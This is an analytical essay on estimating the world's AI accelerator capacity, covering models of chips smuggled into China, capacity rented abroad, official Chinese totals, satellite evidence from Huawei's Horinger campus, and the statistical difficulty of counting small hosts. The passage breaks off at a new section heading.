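Smuggled chips are the least certain part of the stock within China. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined the results of two models, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains ("diversion") and one of the market for them inside China ("resale").

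The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, mostly drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| All others | About 13,000 | About 13,000 |

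Two cases make up almost 90% of the capacity, and courts haven't established the facts of most of the cases. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million of servers reached China, but also that "most of the servers" ordered at the defendants' direction went there. Epoch AI assumes in its model that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of the hardware reached China. For Megaspeed, it allows for the possibility that no chips did.

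The next step in the model is to estimate undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that known cases represent about 25% of the total, with a 90% interval given as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. No one has measured this rate. Epoch AI bases its guess on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that catching one repeat offender often reveals years of earlier transactions. These crimes seem a better comparison than drug smuggling, but there is little reason to expect chip smuggling to be detected at the same rate. Large schemes may also be easier to detect than small ones, in which case investigators could have missed most smugglers and still have found most of the chips.

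The diversion model gives a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. At a detection rate of 25%, that median implies that about 130,000 H100e from the alleged cases reached China, less than half of the 282,000 alleged. The table shows how the estimate changes with the detection rate, using either figure.

| Detection rate | If 130,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China | If all 282,000 did |
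|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 520,000 | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 260,000 | 560,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 | 350,000 |

The top right figure, 2.8 million smuggled H100e, is hard to believe. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, not the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or SpaceXAI. Owners outside those named companies had about 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, by the rough division used earlier for "Other". Smuggled chips would be 80% of that, leaving very little for all the neoclouds and government projects in the rest of the world. Even 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would be nearly half.

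The low end is harder to rule out. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but its own diversion model gives roughly a one in five chance that the total is lower. Epoch AI is more confident than that because of the resale model.

### Smuggling, from the Chinese market

Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so sellers advertise and journalists can find them. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Some sold dozens of chips a month, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000.

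The resale model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. On the model's logarithmic scale, the midpoints of these ranges are about 76 vendors and 1,600 chips each, which gives about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that such vendors sell about 82% of smuggled chips, while end users arrange the rest themselves. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 144,000.

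For 2025 the model uses a wider range for the number of vendors, from 20 to 200, because there was less reporting. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, while the US ban on the H20 was in force. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold over $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. Over both years the resale model gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

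Most of this method comes from Grunewald and Fist. They estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 169,000 chips, with a narrower interval from 66,000 to 440,000. The estimates differ more in computing capacity, at 103,000 H100e for Grunewald and Fist and 159,000 for Epoch AI, because Epoch AI thinks fewer of the chips were old A100s.

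The CNAS figure doesn't independently confirm Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's approach and its range of sales per vendor. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100e isn't independent either. Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024, treated each chip as a full H100e, and simulated 2025 in a similar way. After the Super Micro indictment became public, he raised his median for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

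### Are the two models independent?

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer, so the diversion and resale models should give about the same total, and they roughly do. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The resulting interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a lower end higher than either model's.

Averaging the two estimates should narrow the interval only if their errors are at least partly independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that they are. Five cases appear on both lists, although they involve only about 9,000 chips. More importantly, the $1 billion of sales that the Financial Times found may include servers from the Super Micro scheme. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Super Micro's products, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how much the two overlap. Both models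 also depend on which cases a small number of journalists and prosecutors chose to pursue, and on similar assumptions about which chips smugglers prefer. If fewer of the chips were Blackwells than Epoch AI thinks, both estimates are too high.

A more cautious way to combine the two models is to assume that one of them is right but we don't know which. Drawing half of the results from each would hardly change the median, but it would give a 90% interval from about 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e.

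### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed accounts for 39% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Bloomberg examined. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI takes the difference, 50,000 GPUs, as the number that may have gone to China, and assumes that 80% of them were B200s.

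The published details are not fully consistent. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which retells Bloomberg's findings, says that more than half of the imports were Blackwells but that Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells on their visits. If more than half were Blackwells, Megaspeed imported fewer than 68,000 older chips, so an inventory of 86,000 must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. The visits may have covered fewer sites than the inventory, or taken place earlier.

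A gap between imports and inventory could also have an innocent explanation. The chips could have been in storage, in transit, or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Some of the hardware arrived only a month before Bloomberg's count ended. But most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, which is a long time to leave such expensive chips unused.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and that US authorities say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The customs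 data show imports for months after that, so those chips presumably came from a server maker or from earlier orders.

American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site in the same month. The US Commerce Department put the company on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reported that Singapore was still investigating whether the company had broken local laws. None of these steps has produced a public count of the chips. If the census found all of them, the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. The smuggling estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, because the model already discounts the Megaspeed case heavily.

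New smuggling cases could mean that Epoch AI's estimate is too low. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight GPUs, that would be about 7,300 chips. Epoch AI made its estimate before these charges, though the servers could belong to a scheme it had already counted.

### What procurement records show

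C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers lacked the usual credentials. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

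At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, those shipments would contain about 450 chips. That brings the C4ADS total to around 500 chips, about a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates. The gap is no reason to think Epoch AI's number is too high, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and smugglers have good reason not to name them. The C4ADS findings are better evidence about routes and buyers than about volume.

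### Capacity rented abroad

Zakaria's largest single item is the 1.03 million H100e that he estimates Chinese companies can access outside China, which he calls "the mother of all uncertainties". He assigned ranges to dedicated clusters that Chinese companies have built abroad, including projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. He then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered access. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

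*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets upper and lower limits on the amount rented. The upper limit starts from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting chips sold to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and subtracting those that American AI laboratories use leaves 11 million. A closer look at the "Other" category reduces the number available to rent to about 9 million. The lower limit is 670,000 H100e, the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported.

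The upper limit is not a realistic estimate, because reaching it would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip in the world outside the American laboratories. King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals would raise the figure, but some of the reported capacity may not have been running yet, since developers often announce deals well before a site opens.

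Individual deals are small compared with these totals. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100e, so it would take about 27 such deals to reach a million H100e. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity on five- to seven-year contracts, which suggests that the rented share will grow.

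Adding rented chips to China's total counts them twice in comparisons between countries. The Johor cluster, for example, already counts towards Malaysia's total in a list of sites, and towards America's in a list of owners if Oracle owns its chips. Zakaria's conclusion that China can use more than an eighth of the world's capacity is reasonable, but that share can't go in the same pie chart as other countries' shares from Epoch AI's data. Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9%.

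### The official total

The Chinese government publishes figures for the country's computing capacity. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put AI capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, at the end of 2025. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.

The quoted figure of 1,590 exaflops is given without a numerical precision, and the conversion to H100e depends on it. Official Chinese targets have sometimes used 32 bits. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national goal of 300 exaflops at that precision for 2025. But an H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so 1,590 exaflops at 32 bits would take about 24 million H100s, more than all the capacity chipmakers had sold worldwide. At 16 bits the total would be 1.6 million H100e, and at 8 bits it would be 800,000, which is less than China's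 legal imports and domestic chips combined.

The 16-bit reading is the most plausible and is close to the independent estimates. ChinaTalk's figures give 1.4 million H100e for legal and domestic chips, and 1.8 million with smuggled chips. The official total lies between the two, so it can't show how many smuggled chips there are or whether the government counted any. The total could also be too high if officials added up manufacturers' advertised "sparse" rates, which are double the dense ones.

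The official total is far larger than the combined score of China's machines in the TOP500 ranking, but most of the gap can be explained without thousands of secret supercomputers. The ranking leaves out most cloud data centres and recent Chinese machines. Its benchmark uses 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower than at 16-bit arithmetic. TOP500 scores also record the performance a machine achieved, while the official total is probably a sum of rated peaks.

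### Horinger: one site seen from above

Huawei may have made hundreds of thousands of accelerators, but outsiders can check for them in only a few places. One is Horinger, a Huawei campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of IT power in August 2026, based on images of its cooling equipment and on company disclosures.

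Epoch AI dated the opening of each building from small visual clues in satellite images. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the image. Building 1 had these streaks in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapour was rising from Building 1's cooling towers but not from those of Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Epoch AI left out the campus's northern zone, which doesn't have enough cooling for AI servers.

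The number of chips is less certain than the opening dates. Epoch AI assumes a mix of Huawei's 910B and 910C and multiplies the buildings' capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. If the racks were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

Horinger is large by Chinese standards but has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025 only Building 1 was running, with 19,000 H100e, which accounts for less than 3% of the 700,000 H100e that Huawei had supposedly produced by then. Running all 700,000 would take about 1.5 GW of IT power at Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, or almost nine campuses of Horinger's present size.

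Nobody has publicly identified that many. This is weak evidence against the production estimates, because Chinese companies could have spread the chips across hundreds of ordinary data centres, and Huawei's buyers may have some in storage. The Federal Reserve treats site-level data for China as a lower bound for this reason. Horinger shows that Huawei can install tens of thousands of its chips, but any figure for the national total still depends on estimates of production and trade.

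### What 2026 adds

These totals are for the end of 2025, and China's stock has grown since then. Huawei's expected 2026 output of about 880,000 H100e would alone raise the amount in the country from 1.8 million to about 2.7 million by the end of that year, if the company gets enough memory.

Licensed imports of Nvidia's H200, which has about the same computing speed as an H100, could add more. The US government approved some exports, but Epoch AI found that shipments hadn't begun by the end of January 2026, so none of the figures above includes them. King reported in May that licences were capped at 75,000 chips per customer. Each customer that received its full allowance would increase the end-of-2025 stock by about 4%. To argue what looser controls could lead to, CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a scenario in which the United States exports 3 million H200s in 2026, which would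 more than double the capacity in China.

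## Why are small hosts the hardest to count?

A small host owns or operates too few accelerators to be named in public estimates. Examples include minor neoclouds, universities and companies with a single server room. Researchers mostly count small hosts only as part of what is left after the named owners are counted. Epoch AI's data labels this remainder "Other", and it included roughly 3.5 million H100e of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025.

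### Who is in the remainder?

Epoch AI knows of no complete breakdown of who owns the remaining Nvidia capacity. Neoclouds other than CoreWeave probably own the largest share, possibly more than half, and there are at least dozens of them. The rest belongs to companies that buy their own chips for control or privacy, research organisations such as the US national laboratories, universities, and individuals.

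Some of these owners aren't small. Tesla told investors it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025, though it didn't explain how it converted its chips to H100e. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of its chips, those 15 companies together own at most about 800,000 H100e. Subtracting their chips, Tesla's, and the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled from the total of 3.5 million leaves at least 1.9 million, more than twice CoreWeave's capacity. The remainder would belong to smaller neoclouds, neoclouds in other regions, and organisations that aren't cloud companies.

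Sovereign AI projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Nvidia has said the customers are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments usually promote these projects without owning them, and many of the owners are neoclouds, so the sovereign and neocloud shares overlap and can't be added together.

### Why subtraction magnifies errors

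Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, give or take 2 million, and the named owners have 15 million, give or take 1.5 million. Each of these estimates has an error of 10%. The remainder is 5 million, and if the two errors are independent, its error is

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5 \text{ million}$$

So two errors of 10% become one of 50%. If the errors are correlated, the formula needs another term:

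$$e_R = \sqrt{e_T^2 + e_N^2 - 2\rho\, e_T e_N}$$

Here $e_T$ is the error in the total, $e_N$ is the error in the named owners' chips, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The error in the remainder falls to 1.2 million with a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.5 million, or 10%, with a perfect correlation.

Errors in Epoch AI's estimates are partly correlated, because an error in Nvidia's total changes the estimates for the hyperscalers and for everyone else by about the same proportion. But an error in the hyperscalers' share changes the estimate for everyone else by a larger proportion than their own. If the hyperscalers have 75% of the chips, give or take five percentage points, everyone else has 25% with the same margin, which is an error of 20%. Combined with an independent 10% error in the total, this makes the estimate of everyone else's chips uncertain by about 22%.

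Errors this large have happened. In August 2026, Nvidia reclassified one company, which reduced the non-hyperscale part of the previous fiscal year's data-centre revenue by a fifth without any change in actual sales. Epoch AI counted Oracle's chips twice, which had a similar effect on the "Other" category.

The correlation doesn't reduce the error in the remainder where Epoch AI uses separate evidence, as it does for SpaceXAI and CoreWeave. If Epoch AI has missed 300,000 of SpaceXAI's H100e, the remainder wrongly includes all 300,000 and is about 9% too large.

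Separating small hosts from the larger owners in the remainder requires more subtraction, and each subtraction adds error. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Even if the remainder is exactly 3.5 million H100e, subtracting the smuggled chips leaves anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 million for all the legitimate owners in the group.

### What does a host with 1,000 H100s look like from outside?

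A company with 1,000 H100s in 125 servers would need about 1.5 MW of IT power at 1,472 watts per chip, or 2.1 MW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4. One of the large backup generators at Google's Omaha site could supply that much power.

This site is far below 100 MW, and Epoch AI often misses data centres smaller than that. With some exceptions, its list also includes only data centres that began operating in 2024 or later. If the company put its servers in an older building, the site would usually be ineligible even if someone noticed it. The 2025 dataset of GPU clusters would also have excluded this site, because by then a system needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify.

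A small host probably doesn't have its own building. *Neoclouds*, an essay on the industry's finances, describes even large neoclouds as tenants of landlords who own the land, substations and grid connections. A small host may rent a few rows of racks in a building with many other tenants. The permits and the electricity connection would then be in the landlord's name, and the rooftop cooling equipment would serve all the tenants.

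Financial records are no better, because the company may publish no accounts and never deal with Nvidia directly. According to a 2023 article cited by Epoch AI, complete H100 servers packaged by Nvidia made up only about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Other companies, such as Dell and Super Micro, assembled or sold most of the rest. Nvidia's accounts would therefore record a sale to a server maker, which might then have sold the servers to a local reseller.

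Customs officials would record servers containing 1,000 H100s if they crossed a border, but nobody could pick them out of the national total. At $30,000 per chip, they would be worth $30 million, about 1% of the computer hardware that Malaysia reportedly imported from Taiwan in April 2025 alone. Most journalists are no longer interested in a purchase of this size unless the buyer is smuggling the chips.

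One such host barely affects the world total of 20 million H100e, but a thousand of them would together hold 5% of it, more than CoreWeave does.

### Used chips and gaming cards

Estimates of who owns chips mostly track each chip's first sale. If a hyperscaler later sells its old chips to a small company, the world total stays the same, but the estimate for the hyperscaler becomes too high and the estimate for all other owners becomes too low.

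Sales of old chips by the named owners have probably shifted little computing capacity so far, because old chips are slow. An A100 equals about 0.32 H100e, so if those owners had sold 300,000 of them (an illustrative number), about 95,000 H100e would have moved into the remainder, less than 3% of its size. The number of hosts could change much more, since 300,000 A100s would fill 37,500 eight-chip servers, and a small buyer may need only one server.

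Retirement is hard to distinguish from resale. Epoch AI thinks that Nvidia's data-centre chips typically last between three and six years, so owners of the A100s sold in 2022 may be replacing them now. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 17,000 GPUs it had at the end of 2022 left its fleet during 2023. Those chips could have been scrapped or sold to other companies. Where they went makes no difference to CoreWeave's total, but it would matter to anyone counting the chips at small hosts.

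Estimates of accelerators deliberately leave out gaming cards, which are a different problem. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 GB. It fits on a typical gaming card, which has 8 to 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100.

Gaming cards are also very numerous. Nvidia's revenue outside data centres was about $8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. If half of that came from gaming cards at an average of $500 each (again, illustrative numbers), Nvidia sold 8 million cards in three months, more than the 5.9 million data-centre chips that Epoch AI expects it to ship in all of 2026. Whether to count these cards depends on the question. They are irrelevant to who could train a large model, because they are slow and poorly connected to each other, but a list of everyone who could run a small model would have to include millions of homes.

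### Directories and price lists

The best-known directory of companies that rent out GPUs is SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025). It rated 84 of the 209 providers it tracked in November 2025, up from 169 tracked in March 2025 and 124 in October 2024. The 69% increase in about a year includes both new companies and older ones that SemiAnalysis had only just found, so it doesn't measure the industry's growth.

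The directory also includes intermediaries as well as chip owners. When SemiAnalysis launched its ratings, Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reported that the market overview included brokers, platforms and aggregators as well as cloud companies. A broker may own no chips, and an aggregator offers chips that belong to others, so adding up the capacity that all 209 providers advertise would count some chips twice.

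SemiAnalysis believed that the first edition of its directory covered 90% of the rental market by number of GPUs, though it warned that its list of providers wasn't exhaustive. For the second edition, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) put coverage at 95%. These figures are plausible because the directory includes the hyperscalers, which have most of the chips, but it could still omit many small hosts. King estimated that about 9 million H100e were available to rent outside the American AI laboratories at the end of 2025. If the directory covers 95% of that, the missing 5% is 450,000 H100e, enough for 450 hosts with 1,000 H100s each. The 95% figure also depends on an estimate of how many chips the missing providers own. The directory isn't meant to cover universities, or companies that keep their chips for their own use.

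Providers' price lists usually show which chips they offer but not how many they have. Prices can show whether chips are scarce. According to *Neoclouds*, SemiAnalysis's index of one-year H100 rental prices rose from about $1.95 an hour in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. Demand had evidently grown faster than supply, but the index would have risen the same way in a market of 1 million chips or 10 million.

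### Marketplaces and surveys

On a rental marketplace, owners offer individual machines to strangers, and some of these owners are far too small for any directory. Researchers could collect the listings automatically every day. If a marketplace shows only machines that are free at that moment, they would also need to know the fraction $u$ that customers are already renting:

$$N = \frac{\text{machines listed}}{1 - u}$$

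If the marketplace lists 5,000 unrented GPUs, it has 12,500 in total when customers are renting 60% of them, 25,000 at 80% and 50,000 at 90%. Rising demand can shrink the listings even while the number of machines grows. Some owners also list the same machine on several marketplaces, and others rent everything to one customer on a long contract and never list it.

A survey could reach organisations that don't rent out their chips. The main difficulty is that a few organisations own most of the chips, so a random sample can easily miss them. Suppose a country has 100,000 companies, of which 100 own 10,000 H100e each and the rest own none, so the true total is 1 million H100e. A random sample of 1,000 companies has a 37% chance of including none of the 100 owners, which would give an estimate of zero. It also has a 37% chance of including exactly one, which would give the right total, and a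 26% chance of including two or more, which would give at least 2 million.

Surveyors can reduce this problem by contacting every company likely to own many chips and sampling only the others, but they first have to know which companies are likely to own many. Universities are easier to survey because each country has a known and fairly short list of them. But a single office may not know what each department has bought, and a respondent asked about "GPU capacity" may include chips the university rents from a cloud company.

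### Scanning the internet for model servers

Internet scans look for the machines themselves by trying to connect to every public internet address and recording which ones respond in a particular way. Most of these scans look for Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama has no built-in password protection, so if its owner connects it to the internet without a firewall, anyone can list the models it has.

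*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year of daily scans for Ollama. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* covers 293 days of scanning with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Censys' own *Ollama Drama* (2025) describes a single day in more detail, and Censys (2026) later published a count of 43 AI tools. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* instead uses searches of Shodan, a public index of devices connected to the internet.

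| Source | When | What it counted | Addresses or hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | Ollama, default port | 16,059 |
| Xu and colleagues | Year to February 2026 | Ollama, default port | 152,137 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama | 175,108 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Ollama, any port | 21,100 |
| Censys | Same day | Ollama, without suspected decoys | 10,600 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Ollama in Shodan's index | Over 25,000 |
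| Censys | Mid-2026 | Any of 43 AI tools | Over 294,000 |

The two largest Ollama counts include every address that responded at any time. Xu and colleagues found that about 775 new addresses appeared each day while 761 disappeared, and that the median address was active on only five days. Some of these addresses belonged to temporary cloud machines. Others may have belonged to machines already counted under a different address, since many home internet providers change their customers' addresses. The daily count is therefore a better guide to the number of machines than the yearly one, which is more than nine times as large.

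Censys halved its count by removing suspected "honeypots", decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. More than half of the hosts it first found were on one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there were running at least 49 services, which is strange for a language model server. At Hetzner, a German hosting company, no host was running more than 26. Censys therefore excluded every host with more than 45 services, though this would not have removed a decoy that ran only Ollama.

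A change in the scanning tool can also look like growth. Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers in Shodan's index in September 2025, and the same search found over 25,000 the following April. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* attributes only part of this 22-fold increase to better indexing, but the daily scans suggest that better indexing explains most of it. Apart from a few days with technical faults, Xu and colleagues never found fewer than about 10,500 addresses, so their count can't have risen by much more than half between September and February.

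The scans are even less informative about accelerators, because many of the servers may not have one. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data, smollm2:135m, is only 271 MB and runs easily on an ordinary processor. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 addresses a day, roughly 40% of the total. Of the running models that Censys found, 87% were smaller than 10 GB and only about 1% were larger than 50 GB. The broader count of 43 tools also includes LiteLLM, which passes requests to models hosted elsewhere and so needs no accelerator of its own.

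Even if each of the 16,059 addresses had eight H100s behind it, a generous assumption, they would total about 128,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the remainder, and the real figure must be far lower.

The hosts are also distributed across countries very differently from accelerators. China had 29% of Xu and colleagues' observations, weighted by how long each address was active, and the United States had 22%. In estimates of computing capacity, China has about 9% and the United States around three-quarters. The type of owner is unclear too. SentinelLABS placed 56% of hosts on telecom networks, which include home internet providers, under one classification, but only 32% on telecom and residential networks under another. It couldn't classify between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

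Most owners of valuable hardware don't leave it open to strangers. Xu and colleagues' scans couldn't find machines that were behind firewalls, required a login, or used IPv6, the newer type of internet address. The scans also checked only Ollama's default port, but over a quarter of the Ollama instances that Censys found were on other ports. A company with 1,000 H100s would more likely use other software, such as vLLM, and Xu and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to it. Scans can therefore provide a lower limit on the number of careless operators, but almost no information about how many accelerators careful operators have.

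### Estimating how many hosts two lists both miss

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, releasing them and then catching another batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of hosts:

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of hosts on the two lists and $m$ is the number on both. Suppose one list has 120 hosts, another has 90, and 45 are on both. The first list includes half of the hosts on the second, so it probably includes half of all hosts, which would make the total 240. The two lists name 165 different hosts between them, which leaves 75 on neither list. Chance alone would make the total uncertain by about 30 in either direction.

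The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a host more likely to be on the other. This is rarely true of AI companies. A neocloud that advertises, talks to journalists and publishes its prices is likely to be on every list, and the lists may all miss a company that does none of these things. This makes the overlap too large, so the estimated total is too small.

The error can be enormous. Suppose there are really 100 visible hosts and 1,400 obscure ones, and two researchers make their lists independently:

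| | Visible hosts | Obscure hosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number that exist | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| On the first list | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| On the second list | 55 | 35 | 90 |
| On both lists | 44 | 1 | 45 |

The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, so the formula still gives 240, but the true number is 1,500. A researcher with only the two lists couldn't tell these situations apart.

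If researchers know which hosts are likely to be visible, they can apply the formula separately to visible and obscure hosts. In this example, that would give the right answer on average, but the estimate for obscure hosts would depend on a single match. If chance produced two matches instead of one, that estimate would fall from 1,400 to 700. A third list would help measure how strongly the lists tend to include the same hosts. But adding lists cannot help count hosts that have no chance of appearing on any of them, such as careful smugglers.

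Some errors make the total too high. If one list covers mostly Asia and the other mostly Europe, they will share few hosts, and an overlap of 15 instead of 45 would raise the estimate to 720 hosts. The overlap also looks too small when a company appears under different names in the two lists and nobody notices the match.

A good estimate of the number of hosts would still not give the number of chips. The 75 missing hosts in the first example are probably smaller than the listed ones, so assuming the same average size would overestimate their capacity.

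### Extrapolating from the largest hosts

Another approach is to assume that the sizes of hosts follow a regular pattern. For cities and companies, size often falls steadily with rank, at least approximately:

$$s_k = \frac{s_1}{k^a}$$

Here $s_k$ is the size of the host with rank $k$, and $a$ determines how quickly sizes fall. If $a$ is 1, the second-largest host is half the size of the largest and the tenth-largest is a tenth of its size. Researchers could estimate $a$ from the largest hosts and use the formula to calculate the sizes of the rest.

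Suppose, for illustration, that the 20 largest hosts in the remainder have 800,000 H100e between them and that there are 5,000 hosts in total. The results depend heavily on $a$.

| $a$ | Largest host | 100th host | 5,000th host | Hosts 21 to 5,000 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 170,000 H100e | 4,300 | 190 | 3.1 million |
| 1.0 | 222,000 H100e | 2,200 | 44 | 1.2 million |
| 1.2 | 280,000 H100e | 1,100 | 10 | 0.5 million |

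The combined capacity of the smaller hosts varies sixfold, although the 20 largest have the same total in every row. With $a$ at 1, increasing the assumed number of hosts from 5,000 to 20,000 would also raise the smaller hosts' capacity from 1.2 million to 1.5 million H100e.

Data on the 20 largest hosts probably can't settle which value of $a$ is right, because the sizes of those hosts are uncertain. The difference between the values is clearer around the 100th host, but that is where lists become incomplete. If researchers found every host in the top 50 but only half of those below it, the 100th host on their list would be about the 150th largest. Sizes would seem to fall faster with rank than they do, and the extrapolated capacity of the small hosts would be too low.

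The same formula may also not fit every host. The smallest practical purchase for many companies is a server with eight GPUs, while Nvidia's largest customers negotiate individually for their supply. The formula could fit the large neoclouds well but be badly wrong for universities.

The remainder gives a rough upper limit on the hosts' total capacity. With $a$ at 0.8, the 5,000 hosts would have 3.9 million H100e, more than the estimated 3.5 million of Nvidia capacity in the whole remainder, even before subtracting smuggled chips. This is some evidence for a higher $a$. But if the remainder is uncertain by 22%, it could be as large as 4.3 million, so this check can't exclude 0.8 either.

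### Ethereum, where the total was public

Small hosts are sometimes easier to count. Until September 2022, people all over the world used graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, many with a few cards at home. Nobody had a list of these miners, but anyone could calculate their combined computing power.

Miners competed to add the next block of transactions to Ethereum's public ledger. To win, a miner had to find a number that passed a mathematical test, which took an enormous number of random guesses. The software published the average number of guesses needed, called the difficulty, and adjusted it so that someone succeeded every 13 seconds or so. The network's total rate of guessing, or hash rate, was therefore

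$$\text{hash rate} = \frac{\text{difficulty}}{\text{average time between blocks}}$$

In the summer of 2022, Ethereum miners needed an average of roughly 12 quadrillion guesses to find a block, and they found one about every 13.5 seconds, so the network made about 900 trillion guesses a second. A good gaming card could make about 100 million a second, so the network had the power of about 9 million such cards. This estimate includes cards in bedrooms as well as those in warehouses.

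This worked because all the miners were doing the same task and were paid only if they published proof of their work. AI accelerators do many tasks for many customers, and their owners have no comparable reason to publish anything. Even for Ethereum, the hash rate measured only total computing power. It didn't show who the miners were, which countries they lived in, or whether they were using gaming cards or specialised mining machines. When Ethereum stopped using mining, the hash rate disappeared, so there was no longer any public measure of how many of those cards were still running.

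## Which conclusions survive the errors?

Some claims about the world's accelerators would hold even if the estimates behind them were off by half, while others depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Counting the independent estimates helps to tell these claims apart, because figures that agree may all come from the same source.

### Estimates built from each other

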